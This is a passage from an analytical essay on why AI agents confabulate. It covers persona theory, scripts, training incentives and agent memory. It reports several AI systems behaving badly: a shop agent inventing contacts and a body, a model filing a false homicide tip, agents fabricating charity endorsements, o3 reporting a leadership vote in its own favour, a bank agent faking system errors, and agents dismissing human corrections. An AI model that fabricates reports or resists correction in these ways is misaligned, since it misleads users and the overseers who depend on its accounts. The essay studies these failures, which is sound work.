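A script has a place for the speaker as well as for other people. The most developed account of how a model fills the speaker's place is the *persona selection model* of Marks and colleagues. It starts with *pre-training*, the first of two stages of training, in which a model learns to predict an enormous body of text. Much of that text is by or about people, so to predict it well, the model needs some representation of what different people want, know and would say next. Marks and colleagues call the characters that a model can produce in this way *personas*.

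In *post-training*, developers adjust the model on dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, to make the Assistant's replies more helpful and accurate. Marks and colleagues argue that this stage mostly selects and refines one persona from the model's existing repertoire. On this view, the user is talking to something like a character in a story that the model is writing. They credit the idea to several earlier writers, including Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, who described chatbot behaviour as role play in 2023.

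Many characters in the training text are human, and this shows even in routine answers. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Marks and colleagues treat the shop agent's blazer as a more extreme case of this, in which the model wrote the Assistant as if it were literally a person. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter version for general readers, goes further and describes human-like behaviour as the default, which developers do not have to work to instil. If so, the agent's claim to have a body is less surprising, because shop owners in the training text nearly always have one and a single line about being digital has to outweigh all those examples.

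Machine characters also have stock features. In one test, researchers asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants and wrote the start of its private reasoning for it, including a clause about taking care not to reveal its secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips". The context didn't specify a goal, so the model supplied a long-standing example from writing about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in the model's post-training encouraged that particular goal. The test is artificial, because the researchers created the gap by starting the sentence, but it does show the model filling a gap with a detail that fits the role.

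Their account is mostly about who is speaking. They also describe several other possibilities, one of which is that a model simulates a whole story, with a direction that none of its characters intends. This is closer to a script. They say they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour personas can explain.

### How a role could link one invention to the next

Marks and colleagues discuss a view on which a model implicitly weighs several hypotheses about the kind of text it is continuing and who wrote it. If $s$ stands for one such reading of the situation, the probability of a continuation $y$ after a context $c$ is

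$$p(y \mid c) = \sum_s p(s \mid c)\, p(y \mid s, c)$$

Each reading contributes its own prediction, weighted by how well the reading fits the context so far.

In a simplified example with made-up figures, the writer of the shop's report is either a human shopkeeper or a piece of software. The prompt contains both "owner" and "digital agent", so both readings are possible, and the human reading starts at 20% and the software reading at 80%. A human shopkeeper's report on restocking names a contact 90% of the time, and a program's report does so 10% of the time. The chance that the next sentence names someone is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26%.

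Suppose the model writes the name. The name is then evidence for the human reading, whose probability rises by Bayes' rule from 20% to 0.18 / 0.26, or about 69%. This also makes other human claims more likely. At this point, a human shopkeeper might claim to have visited somewhere in person 10% of the time, and a program 0.1% of the time. The chance of such a claim was about 2% before the name appeared and is about 7% afterwards. If the model writes that claim too, the probability of the human reading exceeds 99%, and a further detail such as wearing a necktie is then almost as likely as it would be from a human shopkeeper.

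In the snowballing experiments, one mistake made closely related mistakes more likely. On this view, inventing a colleague also makes the agent more likely to invent a body for itself, even though sentences about Sarah and about a tie share few words. This would explain how the shop agent's claims could move so far from restocking in a single day.

The calculation is only an illustration. Two readings are too few, and the model may not represent anything so orderly. Marks and colleagues think the strictest version of the view, in which post-training only changes how much weight a model gives its existing hypotheses, is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

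### The shop's inventions as places in a script

Most of what the shop agent invented corresponds to an ordinary part of some workplace situation.

| Situation | What it usually includes | What the agent reported |
|---|---|---|
| Buying from a supplier | A contact person | A talk with Sarah |
| Complaining about bad service | A call to someone more senior | A phone call to the main office |
| Starting a partnership | Signing a contract | A signing at 742 Evergreen Terrace |
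| Delivering goods | Someone who turns up, dressed for work | A blazer, a tie and deliveries in person |
| Raising an alarm | A meeting with security | A meeting with Anthropic's security staff |
| Falling for a prank | Someone who explains the joke | An account of how staff had modified it |

The security meeting fits this view best. The agent really had tried to email the security staff, so its context already contained the first step of a familiar script. In most workplaces, the next step would be a conversation with security. By then the agent had also registered that the date was 1 April, and a prank usually ends when someone tells the victim the truth. The invented meeting supplied both the conversation with security and the end of the prank.

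This view explains other rows less well. A signing needs a place, but nothing in the usual course of a signing suggests a cartoon family's house. The script for dealing with a supplier includes a contact, but that doesn't explain why the agent would put Sarah in that role when it could have used Axel, its real contact.

### A false witness in Philadelphia

In a more recent and much shorter case, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about a homicide to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police website that collects information about unsolved killings, at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026. This case involved no quarrel, no month of history and no role as a shop owner.

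According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), Anthropic had asked the model to generate example tasks on randomly selected web pages and then perform them. The model therefore had to decide what a visitor might do on each page, and nobody had asked it to report a crime. Anthropic's description of the instructions, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, says the model was never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out submitting forms.

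The model reached a page with a tip form for a real unsolved homicide. Its message opened with "I may have information regarding this case". The message then described "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, around the same time. It ended with "Please contact me if this information is relevant."

Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the page described no suspect. The form had optional fields for a name and contact details, which the model left blank.

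The tip went to the site's spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September, during what Centrum.cz's *Claude si vymyslel svědka vraždy a poslal tip filadelfské policii* describes as a retrospective check of a larger set of records. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, and they then found the submission in their own records. Both the police and Anthropic made the incident public on Friday 9 October. According to the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, Anthropic said it had ended the automated testing process responsible and added a validation step for future tests. The department called the delay unacceptable and objected that the system had presented made-up information "as though it came from a person with knowledge of a homicide".

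In the message, the model invents two people, the witness who is writing and the person the witness saw, and an event, the sighting. The most useful evidence about the cause is the word "the" in "the description". A writer who refers to "the description" assumes that the reader already has one. In a typical public appeal, the police publish a description, a member of the public sees someone who matches it, and that person contacts the police. The model wrote the second and third steps as if the first had happened. It took the street from the page in its context and the description from the way such appeals normally go.

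The last line of the message, a request for the police to get in touch, also supports this view. Witnesses often end a tip this way, but this message gave no contact details, so the request served no purpose. A person who wanted a reply would probably have noticed.

The blank fields complicate this view. A name is as much a part of a witness's role as a sighting, and the shop agent readily produced one. Here the instructions prohibited entering personal data, which may be why the model left those fields empty. If so, it followed a specific prohibition about the form and invented freely in the one box that the prohibition did not seem to cover. The model can evidently leave part of a script blank when something in the context directly addresses that part.

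Anthropic's provisional reading is that the model was creating example content and was not trying to deceive anyone, though Search Engine Journal notes that the company may revise this as its analysis continues. On that reading, the model was acting less like a witness than like a tester who fills in a form with dummy text to see if it works. A tester would still need a source for the dummy text, and this text followed the pattern of a witness's statement. The difference between the two roles therefore matters more for judging intent than for explaining where the text came from. Anyone who opened the statement at the police department would still have read it as a claim about a real killing.

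Outsiders can't check much of this. The police have not said which homicide it was, so Anthropic is the only source for the claim that the page described no suspect. The message is also a single output. In a hundred runs on the same page, the model might write "the description" every time or only once, and it might often choose a different task, such as searching for a case by neighbourhood.

### Is a script more than a pattern in text?

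A script is easy to find after the event. If the shop agent had reported a burglar, someone could have pointed out that shops get burgled. The table of the shop's inventions has this weakness, because whoever filled in the left-hand column already knew what was in the right-hand one. The table also omits what the agent could have invented but didn't. Buying from a supplier usually involves invoices and a delivery driver too, and a fair count would include the times when the agent didn't invent them.

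Bower and colleagues got round this problem by asking one group of students to list actions and keeping any action that at least a quarter of them mentioned. Such a list exists before anyone sees the results. (The memory experiments were an exception. They needed 27 versions of the scripts, and surveying students about all of them was impractical, so one of the researchers and a colleague wrote the lists.) Someone could do the same for agents by asking thirty people to list what happens when a small shop has a dispute with a supplier, and only then running an agent through the situation many times. Graesser and colleagues' results suggest that the more typical people think a step is, the more often the agent should falsely report that it happened.

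A harder objection is that scripts may add nothing to the first view. If suppliers have contacts in the text a language model learned from, a contact is a likely continuation, and "script" is just a name for a large group of likely continuations. "Someone matching the description" is a stock phrase in crime reporting, so the model might have produced it without anything like a representation of a police appeal.

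There is evidence that people's scripts involve more than associated words. Dewhurst, Holmes and colleagues (2008), in *Beyond the text*, conclude that the false memories people form from script-based inferences are "not simply due to verbal associations". Bower and colleagues had earlier found a hint of this. Students who had read that a dental hygienist x-rayed Bill's teeth were more inclined to believe they had also read that a nurse checked John's blood pressure and weight. The average rating for such sentences was 2.73 when students had read one story with the script and 4.73 when they had read two or three. Taking x-rays and checking blood pressure are different tasks, but an assistant does both before the dentist or doctor comes in. Bower and colleagues noticed this pattern only after collecting the data, and they warn that the materials were not balanced for the comparison.

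This evidence doesn't transfer easily to models, because people learn the roles at a dentist's office partly by going there, while a model learns them only from text. Evidence from inside the models is more relevant. Marks and colleagues describe work by Lu and others, who found a direction in a model's internal activity that they call the *Assistant Axis*. The Assistant lies at one end, close to helpful professional human characters. When the researchers artificially pushed the activity towards the other end, the model appeared to "forget" that it was an AI assistant. Some conversations, such as emotional ones, also moved the activity away from the Assistant's end without this intervention, and the model behaved less like an assistant. The shop agent's night of argument might have had a similar effect, though nobody has reported measuring it.

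A role in this sense is a state of the model that affects many sentences. This is compatible with the first view, because the state works by changing the probability of each token. But the token loop alone gives no reason to expect that one change would affect what a model writes about its name, its clothes and its suppliers together.

### Changing the role and keeping the gap

The two views lead to different predictions if the model's role changes but the same fact is still missing. Suppose an experimenter prepares two versions of the shop's prompt. One begins by telling the model that it owns a vending machine, and the other that it is a program that logs the machine's stock. Both give an email address for the supplier but no contact person, and both are followed by the same messages and the same request for a report on restocking.

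If invention depends on the missing name and the wording around it, the two versions should invent contacts about equally often. If it depends on the role, the owner should invent more contacts, and also more meetings and visits. The program might also invent just as much as the owner, but make up ticket numbers and timestamps instead of colleagues. A difference in what they invent would be particularly good evidence for scripts, because the gap is identical in both versions.

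Owens, Bower and Black (1979) ran a human version of this experiment in *The "soap opera" effect in story recall*. They had people read about a character's dull activities, but only some readers knew what was worrying the character, such as an unwanted pregnancy. Those readers distorted much of the dull material when they later tried to remember it. Both groups read about the same activities, so the distortion came from what the readers believed about the character.

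In several experiments, researchers changed a language model's role and kept the question the same, though none of the experiments involved missing colleagues. Marks and colleagues describe a model trained on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. Its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so, but it answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, answered that the United States has 38 states, which was true for part of the nineteenth century. Marks and colleagues explain this as a change of character. Someone who uses those names probably lived at that time, and the model answered an unrelated factual question as such a person would.

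The bird result shows that a role can change what a model presents as fact. But the model had presumably learned the correct number of states, so it wasn't filling in missing information, as a model does when it invents a contact at a supplier. The researchers had also retrained the model, which can change more than its role. Anthropic has reported no such comparison for the shop.

Even a clear difference between the owner and the program would not rule out the first view, because the two prompts contain different words. "Owner" could make contacts likely and "program" could make ticket numbers likely, and no role would be needed to explain the difference. An experimenter could use the Assistant Axis to test this by keeping the text the same and changing only the model's internal activity, pushing it towards the Assistant in some runs and away from it in others. If the rates of invented colleagues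 and invented clothes then rose and fell together, the wording could not be responsible.

Such a result would still leave unexplained why the model writes "Sarah" instead of "I don't have a name for our contact", because the role alone allows either. Real shop owners forget names and say so, and real witnesses tell the police that they didn't get a good look. Admitting that something is missing is as normal in these roles as having a contact or giving a description, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did leave a name field blank.

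## Third view: training rewards a finished answer over an admitted gap

On the third view, language models invent names because training rewarded complete answers more than incomplete ones. A model with no name to give would therefore be more likely to make one up, such as "Sarah", than to admit the gap. People often bluff for a similar reason. A shop owner who can't remember a supplier's name may make one up because they expect admitting it to look worse than getting it wrong.

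The best-known version of the argument is in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech. They argue that pre-training, the first stage of training, leads models to make false statements even if all the training text is true. They also argue that many of these falsehoods survive later training because the usual tests give no credit for *abstention*, or saying that something is unknown.

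### Writing true statements and recognising them

Kalai and colleagues compare writing with a task they call Is-It-Valid, which is to read a statement and decide whether it is valid or an error. Half the statements are valid and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as a judge in this task, because it gives every statement a probability. If there are $|\mathcal{E}|$ possible errors, the judge accepts a statement when its probability is above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ and rejects it otherwise. They then prove that

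$$\text{err} \geq 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is false, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of statements that the judge gets wrong, and $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures one kind of poor *calibration*, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and how often things are true. It is usually small after the first stage of training, because a model with a large $\delta$ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

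Suppose the training text never includes a certain person's birthday, so the model assigns each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. One date is right and 364 are wrong. The judge accepts only dates with a probability above 1/364, so it rejects all of them. Half the statements it judges are valid, and it gets all of those wrong, so its error rate is 1/2. With $\delta$ at zero, the formula gives an error rate for the model itself of at least 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. A date picked at random is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also about 99.7%.

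The proof doesn't depend on the model writing one word at a time, so it is more than a formal version of the first view. But it applies only to *base models*, which have been through just the first stage of training. Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database, did sums on a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

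### Facts that appear only once

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the theory gives a rough minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong, since it appears in many documents, but a less famous person's may appear only in an obituary.

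The reason for counting facts seen once goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next thing will be new. A birdwatcher whose list is full of species seen only once can expect to keep seeing new ones. Likewise, a training set full of facts that appear once probably lacks many similar facts.

This minimum doesn't apply directly to the shop. The missing fact there was whom the agent had talked to about restocking, and no training text could contain that. An earlier version of the theory by Kalai and Vempala, as described in *Innovation* (2026), shows how far the theory is from such cases. It defines a fact as something that belongs to the source of the training documents, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia. By that definition, even a true report that the agent had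 messaged Axel would be a hallucination.

An agent also doesn't need to memorise its history, because its log may show whether a conversation took place. If the log shows no conversation with Sarah, the agent could answer correctly by reading it.

A weaker point may apply here. In the theory, a base model learns from its training text how often people answer a question and how often they say they don't know. People who write about a talk with a supplier usually know whom they talked to, so they rarely say they don't. A model that learned from their reports would rarely say so either. This could explain the first view's assumed figures of 90% for a name and 2% for "no one on record", though nobody has measured them.

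### Scoring a guess

Later training could correct this, and some of it does reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues think the field's tests limit how much it helps. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns zero. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that admits when it is unsure.

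They checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded this way and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade each answer from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" might score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

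$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t$ = 0.75, a mistake costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper's text gives this penalty as 2, which doesn't match its own formula.) A model that thinks its answer has a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 on average, so it should abstain. With no penalty, the same guess would be worth half a point.

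The argument depends on developers training their models to score well on such tests. That is plausible, since companies advertise the scores, but the paper doesn't examine any company's training.

### When the grader can't check

The scoring argument also applies to an agent's guesses. If the agent needs an email address for a charity, "info@" followed by the charity's name might be right, and a wrong guess may carry no penalty.

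Unlike a guess on an exam, an invented conversation has no chance of being right. The agent might guess the name of a real employee, but the conversation still didn't happen. A grader who knew this would give the report no points, the same as for an abstention, so the exam argument doesn't explain why a model would prefer the invention.

Training rewards invention over an admitted gap only if graders cannot check reports or rarely do. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a report naming an invented contact scores 1 point if nobody checks it and loses 3 points if someone checks and finds the invention. A report that admits the gap scores half a point. If graders check 5% of reports, inventing a contact scores an average of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 3, or 0.80 points, which is more than admitting the gap. The two scores are equal when graders check 12.5% of reports.

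Developers use scores like these in *reinforcement learning*, training in which a model attempts many tasks and the software makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A false story about how the agent wrote a program doesn't raise the score if the score depends only on whether the program runs, but it could if another model reads the agent's account of its work and judges how good it looks.

### Three hundred emails

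The AI Village is a long-running project in which several agents, each with its own computer and internet access, share a group chat and pursue open-ended goals. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes two weeks in which four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most contained false statements. The agents also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

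One of their goals was to reduce global poverty as much as they could. Claude Opus 4.1 built a tool for checking whether people qualified for benefits, and the four agents promoted it to charities. Only Heifer International replied. Two of its staff wrote separately, one to Opus 4.1 and one to Sonnet 4.5, and both said no.

Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that Heifer had "politely declined but engaged with our outreach", and inferred that the charity had reviewed the tool. It told the other agents that Heifer had declined but also "validated" the tool, and called this "social proof". All four then exaggerated the endorsement over dozens of emails. Their next goal was to create a popular daily puzzle game. They built a copy of the New York Times game Connections and again invented support for it.

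| Claude model | Claims about the benefits tool | Claims about the game |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Heifer found it valuable, and a senior director had tested it | The agent had followed a games channel "for years" |
| Haiku 4.5 | Heifer had fully adopted it, and one or two other charities were about to | Major healthcare organisations across the country had deployed it |
| Sonnet 3.7 | Heifer had praised its potential for addiction recovery programmes | Testimonials and figures for how many people played |
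| Opus 4.1 | Heifer had validated it and was deploying it globally | Many teachers were using it as a daily warm-up |

The emails contain several of the shop agent's inventions. The senior director is a real person in a false role, the teachers are invented users, and an agent that claims to have followed a channel for years has invented a past for itself. One claim, that Heifer had tested the tool's loading speed, had some basis, but the AI Village's o3 agent had run the test.

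Nearly all these claims helped the sender. A charity is more likely to try a tool that another charity uses, and a journalist is more likely to cover a game that people already play. When Sonnet 3.7 made up its figures, its written reasoning noted only that growth metrics would "demonstrate relevance". Tekofsky found no stated intention to lie in the Claude models' reasoning. (Whether such claims count as lies is a separate question.)

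Opus 4.1 had the truth about Heifer in its context and wrote the more useful version, so a missing fact can't explain the claims about the charity. The software included the agent's own notes in every prompt, and those notes contained both Heifer's rejection and Sonnet 4.5's claim of social proof.

The invented addresses let an agent finish an email and send it, but because of them most of the emails reached nobody, and Sonnet 3.7 tried to work out why it got no replies. This fits a habit of finishing the step better than it fits a plan to promote the tool.

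It is hard to say how much of this came from training. Promotional emails usually contain testimonials and user numbers, so the second view also predicts these inventions. The emails about the game mostly began accurately and drifted into fiction after five to ten attempts, which suggests that earlier exaggerations encouraged later ones. That timing also weakens one of the comparisons between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote truthful emails but sent only seven, about the number the Claude models sent before they began to invent things. But GPT-5 also sent seven, and some contained made-up endorsements.

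### Actions that o3 could not have taken

In 2025, the research lab Transluce tested a pre-release version of o3 and found that it claimed to have run code on its own laptop. Transluce suggested that rewarding correct answers might be one cause, because it gives a model no reason to admit that it can't solve a problem. Claiming to have run code might also make an answer look better to a grader who can't check, since a model that has really run code is more likely to have the right answer.

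In the AI Village, an o3 agent insisted that it had a phone and could call venues for the whole team. When people asked for the results of a vote on whether it should stay in charge, it reported a result in its own favour without looking. Sonnet 3.7 then counted the votes and found that nine of the thirteen were against o3. A phone and a favourable vote would both have helped o3 stay leader, but other claims gained it nothing. One user reported that o3 claimed to have spent a weekend reading documents it had processed in 36 seconds. Nobody would believe this claim, and a user would presumably prefer that the reading took less time.

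Later OpenAI models make fewer factual errors. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 22.0% of o3's responses contained at least one major false claim, compared with 4.8% for the thinking version of GPT-5. These figures cover false claims in general, so they don't show how often either model claimed an action it hadn't taken.

GPT-5, the newer model, also did worse than o3 in at least one test. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes a task in which a model could report false readings. GPT-5 justified a refrigerator temperature by inventing a "backup refrigerator" and made up a temperature for that too. o3 was almost always honest on this test, although it was more deceptive than GPT-5 on average across all tests.

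### Does reasoning training make models invent tools?

These cases involve finished models whose training outsiders can't see. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) did the training themselves and measured how much the models invented before and after it.

The researchers wrote requests that each needed one of 296 software tools, such as one that looks up the current time in a town. In one test the model had no tools, and in the other it had a single irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The model was supposed to say that it couldn't do the task. Another language model judged whether it instead invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

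They then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by reinforcement learning on tool-use tasks. One version called tools directly, and another had to write out its reasoning first. Both versions used the same data and reward function.

| Model | Hallucinated with no tool | Hallucinated with an irrelevant tool | Score on tool-use tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
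| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason, then call tools | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

The model that became best at using tools also became the most likely to invent them. The trained version without written reasoning became only modestly more likely to invent tools, although it earned the same kind of reward. The reward argument alone would lead us to expect a large rise in both. Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase has more to do with reasoning than with reinforcement learning in general.

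That conclusion is probably too simple, because the reasoning version also earned much more reward and may have learned the rewarded behaviour more thoroughly. The researchers also switched reasoning on and off in finished Qwen3 models, which separates its effect from that of further training. With no tools, reasoning had a small effect, raising the rate from 4.1% to 5.4% in one model and from 5.1% to 8.8% in a larger one. With an irrelevant tool, it raised the rate from 36.2% to 56.8% in the smaller model, but only from 46.6% to 50.7% in the larger one. Reasoning seems to increase invention, but the jump to 90.2% may require both reasoning and reward.

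The test that offered no tools also has a problem. According to the paper's appendix, the requests named the missing tool and asked the model to use it. A model that pretended to use the tool was therefore repeating something from the request, as in HEAL, and did not have to invent the tool.

In an experiment more relevant to the shop, Yin and colleagues trained the same starting model only on school maths problems, without tools. As its maths improved, it still invented or misused tools more often. Every such problem has an answer, so training on them never rewards a model for saying that something is missing.

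### System errors that never happened

A model's instructions also have to allow it to admit a gap. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) began with an odd exchange during a test of a banking agent built on GPT-4o. The agent was supposed to help customers, stay in character and keep its rules secret, but it could not release billing data without a one-time passcode. It resisted several tricks. Then the tester threatened that the connection to the model would "die", and the agent replied with what looked like a software crash. It answered the next two questions with error messages too, and went back to normal when the tester offered the passcode.

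The researchers report that none of these errors existed in the system. The messages support this. Each includes a memory address containing the letter "w", but such addresses use only digits and the letters a to f. However, the incident was not a controlled experiment, the bank's code and data remain confidential, and the fake crash did not recur in later experiments.

In those experiments, GPT-4o played a bank employee while a second model played an increasingly frustrated customer. The researchers removed the agent's honest options one at a time. While it still had them, the agent leaked data 62 times and broke character 26 times in 360 turns, but it did not invent a system failure. After the researchers took the billing data out of its context and told it not to break character, it began to make up technical excuses. It told one customer that a hand-off between the customer records system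 and the billing module was delayed, though its instructions mentioned only a screen that was still loading.

The agent invented obstacles in six of eight longer sessions, each of 60 turns. It did so in 14 of 240 turns under the milder of two sets of rules and in 71 of 240 under the stricter set, which also forbade it to retract anything.

The inventions always excused the agent, which fits the idea that models learn to give a satisfying answer. However, the instructions had earlier allowed it to offer plausible explanations and had hinted at this kind of excuse, and the strictest version included examples. At that point, only an invention satisfied every rule, so the agent was arguably doing as it was told. Rodríguez and colleagues blame a conflict between training for helpfulness and training for honesty, but they tested only one model and did not vary its training.

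An agent playing a compliance officer gave a more useful result for the reward view. It invented nothing under the milder rules, because its formal manner gave it an acceptable way to leave a question unanswered. It said that a matter was under review or that it was not authorised to comment.

### Sarah earned the agent nothing

The endorsements in the AI Village could have won over a charity, and the bank agent's excuses could have put off a customer. Sarah and the blazer had no such use because readers could easily tell they were made up, which makes these inventions harder to explain by reward.

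A defender of the view can reply that training had already set the probabilities from which the agent wrote before it began running the shop, and that those probabilities need not depend on whether a particular claim would benefit the agent there. If detailed, complete reports were rewarded more during training, the model could go on writing them even for readers who knew the details were false. In the same way, a person who learned at school never to leave a question blank may fill in every box on a form, including the ones that don't apply.

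Some evidence supports this reply. Maths training made a model more likely to invent tools, although the training had never rewarded it for inventing one. The AI Village agents invented email addresses, which defeated the purpose of their emails. The claim about the weekend of reading also fits, but the second view explains it at least as well, because a person who had read the same documents might truthfully have said it.

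But the reply makes the view much harder to refute, because its defenders can attribute inventions that help the agent to the incentive and all others to habit. Testing the view therefore requires predictions about training itself. If the view is right, a model should invent more contacts after reinforcement learning than before it when continuing the same shop log. Rewarding a model for admitting gaps in an unrelated task, such as trivia, should also make it invent fewer colleagues.

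Yin and colleagues ran a narrower version of the second test. They took the model that hallucinated 90.2% of the time and trained it to prefer admitting that a tool was missing over making one up. The rate fell to 55.8%, which was still above the original 34.8%, and the model's score on ordinary tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34. So changing which answer training favours does change how often a model makes things up. But the training and the test both involved missing tools, so the result doesn't show that the model would also invent fewer people.

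Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop and also wrote some of the emails with the most made-up content in the AI Village, where it had seemed the most truthful agent until then. So the same model invents things both when it has something to gain and when it doesn't, though this doesn't show that training produced both behaviors.

Even a habit of finishing answers would explain only some of the shop's inventions. It can explain a named contact in a restocking report, and perhaps the promise to deliver an order in person, since a customer would rather hear that than be told the shop has no one to deliver it. But neither the colour of the tie nor the meeting with security in the agent's own notes helped complete anything that anyone had asked for.

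## Fourth view: the agent's memory creates the gap and preserves the invention

The shop agent recorded its meeting with security in its notes. A language model doesn't change while it works as an agent, so it retains nothing from one day to the next. Its memory is text that the scaffold saves and later puts back into the context. If that text omits whom the agent dealt with, the model has a gap to fill. If the model makes up an answer and the answer goes into the notes, the next session begins with that answer and no sign that anything was missing. On this view, much of the fault lies in the scaffold, which developers could fix without changing the model.

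### How a guess becomes a record

In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Christine Kozobarich, an outside observer of the AI Village, describes how its agents' memory works. Each session starts with a prompt that includes the agent's goal, recent chat messages, its memory file and a limited history of what it did on its computer. The agent takes one action at a time, such as a click or a message. After 40 actions, it decides what to add to the memory file. When the file grows too long, the agent summarises it and continues with the summary. After several rounds of summarising, a conclusion such as "I verified before reporting" may remain without the doubts that once came with it.

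A made-up example shows how this could produce a Sarah.

| Stage | What the agent has or writes |
|---|---|
| Original log | Emailed the supplier's general address about Thursday's delivery. No reply yet. |
| Summary | Arranged Thursday's delivery with the supplier. |
| Report to a manager | I arranged Thursday's delivery with Sarah. |
| Memory note | Sarah at the supplier handles deliveries. |
| Next session | The memory note, without the log |

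Before the model invents a person, the summary has already misrecorded an unanswered email as an arrangement. This makes it natural to ask whom the agent made the arrangement with, but the summary omits the line that would have answered that question. By the last stage, the model has no reason to guess because the invented name is already in its notes. Lin and colleagues use the term *memorization hallucination* for cases in which an agent relies on stored content without checking that it is correct.

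Researchers have started to test these stages separately. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *HaluMem*, describe a memory system as a chain of operations:

$$\hat{M} = U(E(D)), \qquad \hat{R} = R(\hat{M}, q), \qquad \hat{y} = A(\hat{R}, q)$$

A memory system extracts facts from a dialogue and updates its store with them. When a user asks a question, the system retrieves the relevant entries, and the model writes an answer from them. Testing only the final answer can't show which operation went wrong, so Chen and colleagues wrote out the correct result for each stage, with about 15,000 facts in all. In one example, an assistant tells a user that it remembers her friends Linda and Mark supporting her. Her reply mentions Linda and Joseph, but the memory system stores Mark. The researchers found that existing systems tend to produce and accumulate errors while extracting and updating facts,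 and that these errors then reach the answers.

*MemDoctor* (2026) measured what happens to errors in memory by planting them in a system built on one open model, Qwen3-VL-30B. Distorting a record raised the rate of wrong answers by 43 percentage points over a control, and 97% of the wrong answers quoted the distorted record. At the end of the dialogue, 80% of the distortions were still in memory.

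An agent can also re-create a false note from its own work. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how a faulty rule that an agent has inferred can shape its later work, so that the rule reappears when the agent summarises that work. The paper proposes keeping the records of what the agent did, writing a fresh summary for each task and throwing the summary away afterwards.

### Four days of searching for a list

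In the spring of 2025, four agents in the AI Village set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. They brought 23 people to a San Francisco park on 18 June. AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event* describes how they did it, including the days they lost to a mailing list.

OpenAI's o3, which was supposed to find the venue, had already made up a budget. It then claimed to have a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". The list had never existed, but the agents now had a real file whose name suggested that someone had exported 93 contacts.

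All four agents spent the next four days trying to recover the file's contents. Several people told them repeatedly that the file had never existed, but they kept looking. Claude Opus 4 eventually tried to "rebuild" the list by collecting addresses from its mailbox, which produced a list of the agents themselves and the project's help desk. Sonnet did something similar and added three contacts at venues. o3 later included some San Francisco media outlets. The agents gave up only then and accepted that there had been no list. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* puts the time lost at more than eight hours, which fits four daily sessions of two hours each.

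The rebuilt lists apparently contained real addresses. After o3's first claim, the error could grow without the other agents inventing anything. Their searches left a file, chat messages and partial lists, which an agent reading them later could easily have mistaken for evidence that the original had existed.

Tekofsky attributes the spread to sycophantic agreement, meaning that the agents went along with o3 too readily. AI Village adds that the other agents tended to accept o3's claims without question and write them into their memories. But neither account reproduces the memory files from those days, and the agents also shared a group chat, so we can't tell how long the search would have lasted if the claim had been only in the chat.

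Human correction had surprisingly little effect. Kozobarich describes what may be the same episode, although she says the search took a day. In her account, the agents treated the correction as gaslighting because their logs showed them searching for the document and discussing whether it was real, though this proved only that they had searched. Claude Opus 4.5 later wrote a history of the Village that presented the dispute from the agents' side, which was wrong, and said they had chosen "to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements".

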